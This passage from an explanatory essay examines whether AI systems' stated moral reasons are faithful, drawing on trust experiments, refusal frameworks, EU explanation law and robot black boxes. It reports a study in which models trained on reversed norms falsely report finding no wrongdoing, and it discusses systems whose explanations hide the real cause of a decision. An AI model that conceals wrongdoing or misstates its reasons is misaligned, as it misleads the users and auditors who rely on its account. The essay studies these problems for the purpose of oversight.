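score = e^(s/τ) ÷ (sum of e^(s/τ) over the three theories)

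A small value of τ magnifies differences between the shares. Since no share can exceed 1, a result of 0.964 for utilitarianism and 0.014 for deontology is possible only if τ is below about 0.24. If τ were 0.2, a lead of 21 percentage points would give virtue ethics its initial 0.586, against 0.207 for each of the others. The researchers also report each model's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which makes the results look better than a single final test would. The deontological model scored highest halfway through training and then got worse.

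The utilitarian result is still good evidence that a model can learn a pattern of moral choice and apply it to new cases. But the test measured only the choices, not whether the written reasons had become more faithful. One way to test that would be to plant a cue in the same dilemmas.

### Judging the account that the system offers

*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) argues that stated reasons can be worth auditing even if they are unfaithful. A body that holds someone accountable judges the explanation they give, because it cannot observe their thinking. The paper suggests treating an AI system as a "proxy actor" in this relationship, but not as morally responsible. The system's reasons serve as evidence of the norms it has picked up, which an auditor might trace back to the training data.

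Their experiment used three fairly small models and rules about fairness and cheating from Social Chemistry 101, the largest source of Delphi's training data. They trained one version of each model on the original rules and another on reversed rules written by GPT-5 mini, most of which appealed to self-interest. In one dilemma, the system is an auditor that has discovered that executives intervened in a decision to favour someone. The LLaMA model trained on the original rules chose to reveal this, citing transparency and fairness. The version trained on reversed rules chose to report that the investigation had found nothing, citing confidentiality and the risk to the company's reputation.

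Two researchers classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had produced them. The sample for LLaMA had 20 responses for each combination of version and instructions. Without special instructions, 85% of the reasons from the LLaMA version trained on reversed rules appealed to self-interest, while the original model's reasons were mostly about safety rules or moral principles. Pixtral showed a similar shift but also produced a lot of incoherent text. Qwen, the third model, changed less, and about 70% of its reasons were still moral after training on the reversed rules.

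This shows that stated reasons can reveal a change in training, at least a drastic one. An auditor who compared a chatbot's reasons before and after an update might notice such a shift without access to the model's internals. Even if the reasons played no part in the choices, they would be worth examining, because users read them and may adopt them. A well-argued case for concealment may do more harm than a confused one, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that it is harder to challenge. Most answers from the reversed version of LLaMA were wrong by the original rules but consistent with the rule they stated.

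Tracing the reasons to their source is harder. When the researchers instructed the original LLaMA model to ignore ordinary norms, 85% of its reasons appealed to self-interest, the same figure as for the version trained on reversed rules. An auditor who saw only the reasons could not tell whether to question the company that trained the model or the one that wrote its instructions. When instructed to be honest and fair, the reversed version cited moral principles in every sampled response, so its reasons no longer revealed its bad training.

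The researchers also compared the wording of the training data and the outputs. Keywords such as those about self-interest appeared with similar frequency in both, but the phrases that best distinguished the versions ranked in roughly the opposite order. The link between data and reasons is therefore less clear than the term "audit trail" suggests. The researchers knew in advance what the training data contained, whereas a real auditor would have to work backwards from the reasons.

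The argument from accountability is incomplete too. A court or disciplinary panel judges the account a person gives, but it also compares that account with emails, witness testimony and what the person did on other occasions. If a manager said he rejected a candidate for lack of experience, but had hired five people with less, the panel would not simply accept his explanation. An AI system's stated reasons need the same kind of check, and planting cues is one way to do it.

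A review panel at the nurse's hospital could check the chatbot's reason by asking whether the woman was more likely to recover, and whether the hospital accepts that as grounds for allocating a bed. It could also read a few hundred past recommendations to see which grounds the chatbot usually cites, and whether it applies them equally to young and old patients. These checks would not show whether the supervisor's remark decided the case. Someone would have to delete the remark and run the question again several times, since the same prompt can produce different answers.

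## Experiments on what reasons do to trust

Most people who receive a moral verdict from a machine have only the stated reasons to go on. A nurse on a busy ward, for example, has no time to delete her supervisor's remark and run the question several more times. Experiments on how such reasons affect people have produced conflicting results. In these experiments, some people see a machine's decision or advice with reasons, and others see the same decision or advice with different reasons or none.

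The best evidence that reasons help comes from *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (Phillips and Malle, 2025), which reports three experiments with a total of 3,596 participants. Norms often conflict, so a robot that follows one will sometimes have to break another, and some of the people around it will disapprove whatever it does. People in this position justify themselves. Phillips and Malle tested whether justifications repair trust in robots, and whether they do so better than simply explaining what happened.

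For them too, a justification differs from an explanation because it names the norms and values the action upheld. Suppose the care robot calls the doctor although the patient asked it to keep her missed doses private. "I called because you had missed two doses" would be an explanation. "I called because your life was at risk, and protecting it matters more than keeping a secret" would be a justification.

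Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done. Phillips and Malle replicated and extended this result across the three experiments. It also agrees with their 2023 study of robots in dilemmas where both acting and not acting may violate a norm. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that justifications in that study preserved trust and reduced blame, whereas correct causal explanations did not.

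Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular action but still recognize its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. The patient might be angry about the phone call but still think that a robot that weighs her privacy against her life will probably decide sensibly in future. That inference is reasonable only if the justification is faithful to how the robot made its decision, and the patient cannot tell this from the words.

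Earlier studies found much weaker effects. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, Banks and Koban (2021) had a robot explain morally ambiguous behaviour in one of five ways: as serving itself, serving others, or doing what is good, logical or normal. When participants watched the robot on video, the type of explanation did not significantly affect their moral judgements or trust. When the robot was in the room, participants held it less responsible for behaviour related to liberty and oppression if it explained the behaviour as normal, but they did not trust it more.

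An appeal to what is good comes close to a justification, so these results are hard to dismiss. The difference may arise because such an appeal is vague. A robot that makes one doesn't tell the patient that it put her life above her privacy, and perhaps people give a robot credit only when it names the value it protected. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by comparing "it was the right thing to do" with a justification that names both conflicting norms.

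### Advice with the argument removed

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, studied advice instead of actions. Participants first read a transcript in which someone asks whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, and gets an answer. They then judged the version of the trolley problem in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would save five people.

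The answers came from ChatGPT in December 2022, when it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers chose one answer of each kind. They made a second version of both by deleting the argument and leaving the recommendation as it was. They told some participants that the adviser was ChatGPT and others that it was a moral advisor, which gave eight groups. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could later identify both who had advised them and what the advice was. The table shows how many of them thought it right to push the stranger:

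| Adviser | Argument | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The two recommendations led to results 43 to 59 percentage points apart, depending on the adviser and the argument. The argument made no significant difference in any of the four comparisons. With an average of about 160 people per group, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, but not one nearly as large as the recommendation's.

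Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT has since stopped taking sides on the trolley problem. The age of the transcripts matters even though they weren't testing the latest model. Each argument was only a few sentences long, and a current chatbot could write a longer and better one, which might have more influence.

After giving their judgement, participants rated the plausibility of the advice and the moral authority of the adviser from 0 to 6. Among those who had followed ChatGPT, plausibility averaged 4.31 with the argument and 3.49 without. For the moral advisor, the averages were 3.79 and 3.13. Authority was also higher with an argument, at 2.79 against 2.29 for ChatGPT and 3.19 against 2.83 for the moral advisor. The argument apparently made the advice look better without making more people follow it.

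Participants also rated the same advice as significantly more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT, even though they saw ChatGPT as less of an authority. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people rationalise their judgements afterwards. A dilemma is unpleasant, so people welcome any advice that gets them out of it, well founded or not. Someone who has followed a chatbot can't tell herself that she deferred to an authority, so she may need to believe that its advice was especially sensible.

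### A robot that crosses the line

In a much smaller study, *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) had 20 people sit inside a "comfort zone" about a metre wide on each side, marked on the floor with red tape. They told each participant that no robot should cross the tape. While the participant worked on a dot-to-dot puzzle, Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, approached to scan the puzzle, which required entering the zone.

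Each participant went through this four times. In two rounds the robot asked for permission to cross, and in the other two it crossed without asking. In one round of each pair, it also explained that it needed information for its next task and had to come closer to get it. It gave this explanation before asking or, when it did not ask, after crossing. A researcher secretly controlled the robot, as is common in robot experiments, so the stated reasons were scripted and played no part in any decision by the robot.

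Participants trusted the robot significantly more when it asked first (p < 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.491), nor did they significantly change the effect of asking. The result for explanations is surprising because the researchers measured trust by averaging six ratings, including whether the participant understood why the robot had acted and whether its explanation was helpful. Both ratings should have favoured the rounds with explanations.

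The interviews suggest why the explanations achieved so little. Several people objected to the timing. One participant thought an explanation after the crossing was no comfort, but one beforehand could have increased her trust, even if the robot had then crossed without permission. Another participant was offended and hesitated to show the robot his puzzle. The explanation made him less uncomfortable, but he still didn't accept what the robot had done. Two others found the task so simple that they needed no explanation.

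The design cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of control, because the early explanation always came with a request for permission and the late one never did. A test that separated them would have the robot explain itself at the line and then cross without asking.

### Why the results differ

Sample size explains only part of the conflict. With 20 participants, the Pepper study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, so it may have missed a small increase in trust from explanations. But Krügel and colleagues had more than 60 times as many participants and still found no effect of arguments on judgements.

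The type of reason matters more for the Pepper study. The robot told people that it needed information for its next task, which explains why it invaded their space but not why the task was more important than their comfort. Under Phillips and Malle's distinction, this was a mere explanation, and their results suggest that its effect would be weak. The participants may also have been harder to win over than outside observers because it was their own space that the robot had invaded.

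This doesn't account for Krügel and colleagues' result, because ChatGPT's arguments were meant to justify its advice. Here the results differ because the researchers measured different things. Phillips and Malle measured what people thought of the robot after it had acted, so participants could consider it trustworthy while still disagreeing with it, whereas Krügel and colleagues measured whether people adopted the adviser's view. Arguments were associated with higher ratings of plausibility and authority, which are closer to Phillips and Malle's measure. The comparison is rough because those ratings come only from people who had followed the advice, but the two studies may not conflict at all, since reasons can improve people's opinion of a machine without changing how many do what it recommends.

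Opinion and behaviour can also differ in the opposite direction. The people who questioned Delphi rated it as trustworthy but did not intend to rely on it. A hospital that wants to know how a chatbot's reasons will affect its nurses should therefore test whether those reasons change which patients they admit, rather than rely only on a questionnaire about trust.

### Chatbots against a newspaper's ethicist

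Other researchers have compared chatbots with experts. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated GPT-4o's advice slightly above that of the New York Times' ethics columnist, and also above that of a representative sample of Americans. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o's training data partly covered the period of the columns, so the model may have seen some of them before. They also object that such studies relied on laypeople, who might overlook subtle flaws, and that participants did not know where the advice came from.

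Meincke and colleagues used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release in March 2023. They gave GPT-4 one of the columnist's replies as a model, so that readers would not simply be choosing between styles. In a pilot study, they recruited 18 academics and clergy, 69 business students and 100 people from an online panel. Participants who rated single pieces of advice found the two sources about equally useful. Those who had to choose preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The online panel chose it 59.6% of the time, the academics and clergy 55.5% and the students 51.3%. Of the three groups, only the online panel differed significantly from an even split.

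The main experiment tested whether 642 people would want such advice. In the first group, 72.6% preferred a human expert to an AI system such as ChatGPT before seeing any advice. A second group read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, and 53.2% preferred the human's. A third group read them without labels, and 46.3% preferred the human's.

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people's aversion to AI advice shrinks when they experience its quality, but their first two groups answered different questions. The first group was asked whom they would rather consult, and the second was asked which of two texts was more useful to the reader who had written in. Someone might find the chatbot's text more useful and still want to talk to a person about her own marriage. The second and third groups answered the same question, so the difference of about 7 points between them is a better estimate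 of how much the label "AI" counts against the advice.

Meincke and colleagues use "quality" to mean how useful people found the advice. They expect people to trust language models more than other algorithms because the models' written reasoning gives the advice a transparent basis. Anyone can read and assess that reasoning, but tests with planted cues have shown that it can leave out what influenced the answer. The experiment can't show how much the reasons contributed to people's preferences, because both the columnist and GPT-4 gave them.

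Tone can also affect trust. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Each participant chatted about personal stress for about six minutes with a bot that was either warm, with sympathetic remarks and emojis, or formal and efficient. The bot then gave advice on a moral dilemma, either accepting harm to some to prevent greater harm or refusing to cause any harm.

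Neither tone was better overall. When the dilemma did not involve a risk of death, participants tended to trust the warm bot more. In life-or-death dilemmas, they attributed more moral agency and moral emotion to the formal bot, especially when it recommended the trade-off. Zhang thinks people may want clear explanations when the stakes are high, but the experiment varied the bot's tone, its advice and the severity of the dilemma, not whether it explained itself. At least some of the trust in this experiment had little to do with reliability, because a few emojis in a conversation about stress don't show whether a bot gives good moral advice.

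People do not always notice such influences. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Many in the robot group doubted that a machine could understand morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them described following its advice blindly. Those who complied gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. These statements do not prove that the advice had no effect, since most of Krügel and colleagues' participants could presumably have given their own reason for whichever view they had just been advised to take.

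### What a robot should mention when it refuses

A robot that refuses an order has to decide which reasons to give. If someone asks it to fetch a colleague's backpack so they can break into his laptop, it may have two reasons to refuse: helping would be wrong, and its arms are too weak to carry the backpack. If it says only that helping would be wrong, people may think it could carry the backpack. If it says only that its arms are too weak, they may think it would have helped if it had been stronger.

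Hanson and colleagues tested which kind of refusal people prefer. They showed 97 Americans videos in which someone orders a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee. Participants already knew that pushing would be somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible. Each person saw three of the nine possible orders, watched four refusals of each, and chose the best. The four refusals gave no reason, a moral reason, the probability that the robot would fail, or both the moral reason and the probability.

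| Refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 |
| Moral reason and inability | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| Inability only | 13 |

In 89% of cases, people chose a refusal that included the moral reason. They were almost evenly split on whether the robot should also mention its inability. Some felt that mentioning it weakened the moral message. One participant objected that throwing ability should not decide whether a robot throws liquid on people. Others wanted as much information as possible, or thought the requester would be less likely to ask again after hearing both reasons.

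The choices hardly varied with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the movement. Hanson and colleagues caution that people saw all the requests as wrong. Throwing, pushing or dropping even an empty cup averaged 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness. The results may not apply to a request that breaks only a minor rule of politeness, where a moral lecture could annoy people.

The experiment measured which refusal people liked, not whether it made them trust or understand the robot. The two reasons resemble those for the lie to Mr Smith, since each is enough on its own. If both played a part, a faithful answer would have to mention both, yet nearly half of the choices were for the moral reason alone. The participants already knew what the robot could do, so the omission would not have misled them. But a new user given only the moral reason might conclude that the robot is good at throwing, and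 ask it to throw something away.

### Reasons that determine who has the last word

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, give the reasons for a refusal a practical function. They propose that the type of reason should determine whether the user may override it, and what the machine has to provide in support:

| Reason for refusing | May the user override it? | What the machine must provide |
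|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | A record of what it tried and what happened |
| Danger to the user | Yes | A safety analysis |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No | A safety analysis |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | A safety analysis |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | The norm at stake and the reasons for it |
| Inefficiency | In an emergency | The responsibilities that take priority |

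A user who overrides a refusal must have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. For moral and legal refusals, Slavkovik and colleagues also want a structured dialogue in which the user contests the machine's reasons. In one of their examples, a passenger who has to get to hospital orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The taxi would have to name the traffic rule and its purpose. The passenger could then argue that the emergency matters more, and take responsibility for the turn. This would support accountability by creating a record of who insisted on breaking the rule and what they knew at the time.

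The distinction between danger and immorality is harder to defend. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a user should not be able to override a refusal that protects nearby workers, because the workers have not consented to the risk. But they also discuss an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing private information such as passwords. They class this as a moral refusal, which the user may override. The people who would receive the emails haven't consented either, and a fraudster's promise to accept liability is unlikely to help them. It would be more consistent to ask whether the order threatens anyone other than the user, whatever the type of harm.

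The proposal also makes faithfulness more important. Suppose a robot taxi refuses a detour because the company that owns it wants it back in the city centre for the next customer. A passenger with an emergency could override that refusal, because the reason is only efficiency, but she could not override it if the taxi cited a danger to pedestrians. The company would therefore have an incentive to program the taxi to cite safety whenever possible, and a passenger in a hurry could not check whether the danger was real. An inspector could compare the stated danger with the taxi's sensor records if the company had to keep them. Slavkovik and colleagues' safety analysis would be a good start, but somebody independent would have to read it.

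### Trust that follows reliability

Most of these experiments measure whether people approve of a machine, prefer it or follow it, not whether they do so only when the machine deserves it. A company that wants customers may not care about the difference. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* notes that computer scientists are building AI in ways they hope will increase trust and therefore use. But more trust benefits the user only if the machine is good enough. Zhang, who tested warm and formal chatbots, would like people to trust AI "more wisely" rather than more. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) point out in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may distrust AI systems for rational reasons. A persuasive justification that overcame this distrust would leave them worse off if the system still treated them unfairly.

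An experiment on warranted trust has to include advice that people ought to reject. A simple measure is:

discrimination = share who follow sound advice − share who follow unsound advice

Discrimination is 100 percentage points if people follow all the sound advice and none of the unsound advice, and 0 if they follow both equally often. The following invented results, for an adviser whose advice is sound half the time, show why average trust is a poor substitute:

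| What the adviser provides | Follow sound advice | Follow unsound advice | Average | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 70% | 60% | 65% | 10 points |
| Verdict and persuasive reasons | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10 points |
| Verdict and faithful reasons | 80% | 30% | 55% | 50 points |

The faithful reasons are much more useful than the persuasive ones, although they reduce average trust by 10 points. The persuasive reasons increase it by 20 points but leave people no better at recognising bad advice. Researchers who measured only average trust would therefore recommend the persuasive reasons.

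Krügel and colleagues' experiment comes close to measuring discrimination, though that was not its aim, because the same adviser recommended opposite judgements to different people. If pushing the stranger is wrong, 73% of the people who got sound advice from ChatGPT with an argument agreed with it, as did 70% of those who got unsound advice with an argument, so discrimination was 3 points. Without the argument, 77% agreed in both cases, so discrimination was 0. If pushing is right, the figures are −3 points with the argument and 0 without it. Whichever view of the dilemma is correct, the arguments did almost nothing to help people tell good advice from bad.

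The trolley problem is a hard test, though, because utilitarians defend pushing the stranger and Kantians reject it. Both arguments were respectable, so readers had no obvious mistake to find. Reasons might help more when the advice contains a flaw that the reader can discover. In a better experiment, doctors could read 40 cases like that of the care robot's patient, each with a medical file. Some of the robot's recommendations would rest on a mistake, such as the old dose, or would ignore a competent patient's refusal. Nearly everyone would recognise these faults once they noticed them, so the researchers would not have to settle disputed moral questions first.

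One group of doctors would see only the recommendations. A second would also see reasons taken from the calculation that produced them, and a third would see reasons a language model had written to make each recommendation sound as convincing as possible. In each group, half the doctors would work with a robot that was right 90% of the time and half with one that was right 60% of the time. The researchers would record what the doctors did and ask how much they trusted the robot. If faithful reasons support warranted trust, the second group should rely less on the poor robot than on the good one, and should reject the poor robot's mistakes more often than the other groups.

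Some evidence suggests that people pay attention to whether a machine's reason makes sense. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch studied how people respond when a robot offers them a cookie and two dollars. People tend to suspect a hidden catch unless they get a sufficient explanation. In earlier experiments, the robot had explained that it had eaten cookies with friends, which Lebrun and colleagues considered implausible for a robot. As the paper's title indicates, a plausible explanation reduces the suspicion. But plausibility is only a partial check, because a false reason can also be plausible. People know that robots don't eat cookies, but they could easily believe that a woman was given a hospital bed because "she is more likely to recover", even if a supervisor's preference decided the matter.

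The experiment with the doctors would therefore need a few cases in which the robot is right for a bad reason. For example, it might recommend respecting a patient's wish not to call the doctor only because calls cost money. Following that recommendation would do no harm, so the measure of discrimination would not detect the problem. The researchers could change the case so that the patient wants the call, and ask the doctors what the robot will recommend. Doctors who had seen the faithful reason should predict that the robot will still avoid calling. Those who had read a fluent sentence about the patient's right to decide would probably expect it to recommend the call.

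## A refused phone contract: what the law requires a system to explain

The company that runs an automated system usually chooses which reasons people see, unless the law requires it to say more. A customer in Austria, called CK in the court documents, relied on such a law after a mobile phone company refused her a contract for €10 a month. The company had used an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how the firm had made the assessment, and the dispute led to a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

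To make this credit decision, the program assessed whether CK was likely to pay her bills, not whether anyone had acted rightly. The case matters here because the Court had to decide what counts as an adequate explanation of an automated decision. Its answer would presumably also apply to a program that allocated hospital beds without human involvement.

### An explanation that fits everyone

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The firm had already sent her a score and explained that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

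An invented program shows how little this means. It gives each applicant between 0 and 100 points for age, for address and for time at that address, and takes the average:

score = (age points + address points + time points) ÷ 3

An applicant with 70, 20 and 60 points averages 50 and misses the pass mark of 55. The firm could truthfully tell her that it weighted her data equally, but it could tell every successful applicant the same thing. It would help her more to know that her address earned only 20 points and that 35 would have been enough.

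In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The ruling became final, but the firm provided no further information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had met its obligation. CK challenged that decision before another court in Vienna.

That court noticed that the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK suggested her credit standing was very good, yet the profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who recommended disclosing CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also recommended that the firm list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information. The Vienna court then asked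 the Court of Justice how much of this information EU law required the firm to disclose.

### The procedure "actually applied"

Dun & Bradstreet only supplied a score, and it was the phone company that refused the contract. This matters because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice addressed this point in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, another credit-scoring firm. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when entering into or ending a contract. The Court did not settle what the person may learn about the score.

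In CK's case, the Court began with the wording of the regulation, which differs between languages. Some versions require useful or relevant information and others require important information, while the English "meaningful" can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. Where the English version has "logic", the Czech uses a word meaning "procedure" and the Polish one meaning "principles", and the Court adopted both.

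The Court reasoned that people can't effectively use their rights to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. It concluded that the GDPR gives them a genuine right to an explanation. The firm must explain, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the firm used. The firm has this duty even if its system is complicated.

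The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The care robot's sentence about the patient's right to decide would fail that requirement, however well it described her rights, because the phone charge had determined the ranking. A chatbot's own account of its decision would also need further evidence, since tests with planted cues show that such accounts often omit what changed the answer. In CK's case, the Court held that if the real profiling differed from the version she received, the firm must explain how it obtained the real result.

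A firm cannot meet the requirement just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Much of the expert's list would therefore not have worked as an explanation for CK, although an auditor would want those items.

As a simpler alternative, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed CK's result. This is a contrastive explanation, like the one the care robot's doctor needed. In the invented example, the firm could truthfully give the applicant any of three explanations: she would have passed with 35 points for her address, with 85 for her age, or with 75 for time at her address. A firm that wanted to avoid a complaint might mention only the last, which sounds the most reasonable. The judgment does not specify which variations a firm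 has to show.

### Trade secrets before a judge

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a company's trade secrets. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because the interests involved vary from case to case. A firm that wants to keep part of the explanation secret must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the twelve months of scores on the expert's list, and neither reason for secrecy should leave CK without any information.

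This arrangement suits explanations by variation. In the invented case, the firm could show its points tables to the judge but tell the applicant only that a different address would have changed the result. The judge could then repeat the calculation to check this.

The applicant, CK, could not check the explanation herself. The Vienna court had worried that firms would be free to give false explanations unless people could check them. The Court of Justice did not make being able to check an explanation a condition of its being meaningful. It pointed out that CK has a separate right to check that the data about her are correct. But a firm can put correct data into a different formula from the one it described, so she still depends on an authority or a judge being willing to check the explanation.

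### Article 86 and the decisions people make with AI

The GDPR's rules leave a gap when a person makes the final decision and does not rely heavily on the score. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers many such cases. It gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Article 86 requires a deployer to explain a decision to the person affected if three conditions are met. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision-making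 procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Suppose an employee of a phone company reads a customer's poor credit score, looks at their past payments, and refuses the contract. Under Article 86, the company would have to tell the customer how the score influenced the refusal and what else counted. If the scoring firm had sent the employee only a number, she could explain its role in the decision but not the reasons for it, much like a doctor with a score from METHAD.

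The care robot might fall outside Article 86. The Act can also class a system as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, but Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III.

### Does Article 86 apply now?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act formally applies from 2 August 2026. Article 113 sets that date for the whole Act except certain listed provisions, and Article 86 is not one of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July, left Article 86 unchanged but postponed three sections of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules for high-risk systems. Those sections will apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

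Hardly anyone may be able to use Article 86 yet. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system legally has that status before December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the rules start to apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers systems already in use today and new copies of an old model, so an unchanged scoring program could remain outside the Act for years. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, they and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

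The amending regulation does not specify how Article 86 fits with these delays, and a court may eventually have to decide. If a bank refuses someone credit in October 2026, that person can cite Article 86, but the bank has a strong counterargument. The delays do not affect the right CK used under the GDPR.

People also need to know that a system was used before they can ask about it. Another provision of the Act requires deployers to inform people about the use of high-risk systems. This provision has a grace period too, as Digital Policy Alert reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

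### A flight recorder for robots

CK needed a few clear sentences about one decision. Someone investigating an accident needs the details that such sentences leave out, recorded by the system at the time. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed the "ethical black box" for keeping such records.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes how the device could record the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, a component that restrains the robot from acting unethically. After an accident, an investigator could use the record of the moments before it to find out exactly why the robot made the wrong decision. This would help to establish who was accountable and to prevent a similar accident.

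Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft technical standard, which they published for comment. The box receives data from the robot but sends nothing back, so it cannot affect what the robot does. It stores one record about the robot and the person responsible for it, one about the contents of the box, and a long series about the robot's operation. The last kind can include:

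| Contents of an operating record | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Time on the robot's clock | Required |
| Checksum, a number for detecting damaged records | Required |
| Battery level | Optional |
| Motor commands and actual positions | Optional |
| Camera images and sound | Optional |
| Text commands and replies | Optional |
| Decision and the reason for it | Optional |

A robot can therefore comply with the draft without recording any reasons. It makes sense for the field to be optional, because many robots have no reasons that a program could write down, but a manufacturer could also leave the field empty to hide embarrassing ones.

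Even a completed field can mislead an inspector. If the care robot's speech module supplied the reason, the box would preserve the sentence about the patient's rights, and the inspector might mistake it for the cause of the ranking. A record of the points for each action would show the phone charge. The internal states proposed for recording in the 2017 paper are therefore more useful for finding the cause than a reason in words.

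The box also has limited space, so once it is full, new records overwrite the oldest ones. A box that holds 100,000 records and stores one per second covers less than 28 hours. If the patient collapsed on Friday and the robot kept running, the records of her missed doses would be gone by Monday. The draft's checksum also would not reveal deliberate changes, because anyone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum for it.

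Winfield and his colleagues also want the box to help robots answer users who ask "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that a robot would have to read its own box to do this, which would break the rule that data flow only one way. A separate program that reads a copy of the records might avoid the conflict.

### A staged accident in a warehouse

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, report a February 2024 trial of the box. Volunteers played warehouse workers, managers and a paramedic. One of them, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton to help him lift things. The box was meant to store a set of twelve readings every second, covering the electrical activity of his arm muscles, the signals to the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

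In the story, Paul gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores his manager's advice to take a break and keeps lifting boxes alone. A box falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. Paul later says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself. His manager suspects he was too upset to control it properly.

Two volunteers who did not know the script then inspected the scene, interviewed everyone involved and examined the data from the box. Every reading had dropped to zero at the time of Paul's accident, so they concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the researchers had disconnected it as part of the plan. The data supported Paul's account over his manager's theory.

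The scuffle was harder to reconstruct. Mike accused Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him, and Paul denied it. The data showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul might be telling the truth. But the investigators had little confidence in this because an unplanned fault had kept the box from recording the muscle signals. The readings were also a second apart, so they might have missed a quick shove.

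The trial shows that such data can settle some disputes between witnesses and that investigators still need their accounts. A faulty recorder might also have produced a row of zeros, but the paramedic had found the exoskeleton too stiff to move Paul's arm, which fits a loss of power. An exoskeleton makes no moral decisions, so the box recorded no moral reasons. The trial therefore did not test the box's most ambitious purpose, which is to help investigators reconstruct moral reasons, such as why a care robot put a warning above a phone call.

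### Different levels for different people

The ethical black box serves mainly investigators and engineers. A published standard, IEEE 7001-2021, also covers other groups. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which treats transparency as measurable and testable. The draft distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, agencies that certify safety, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

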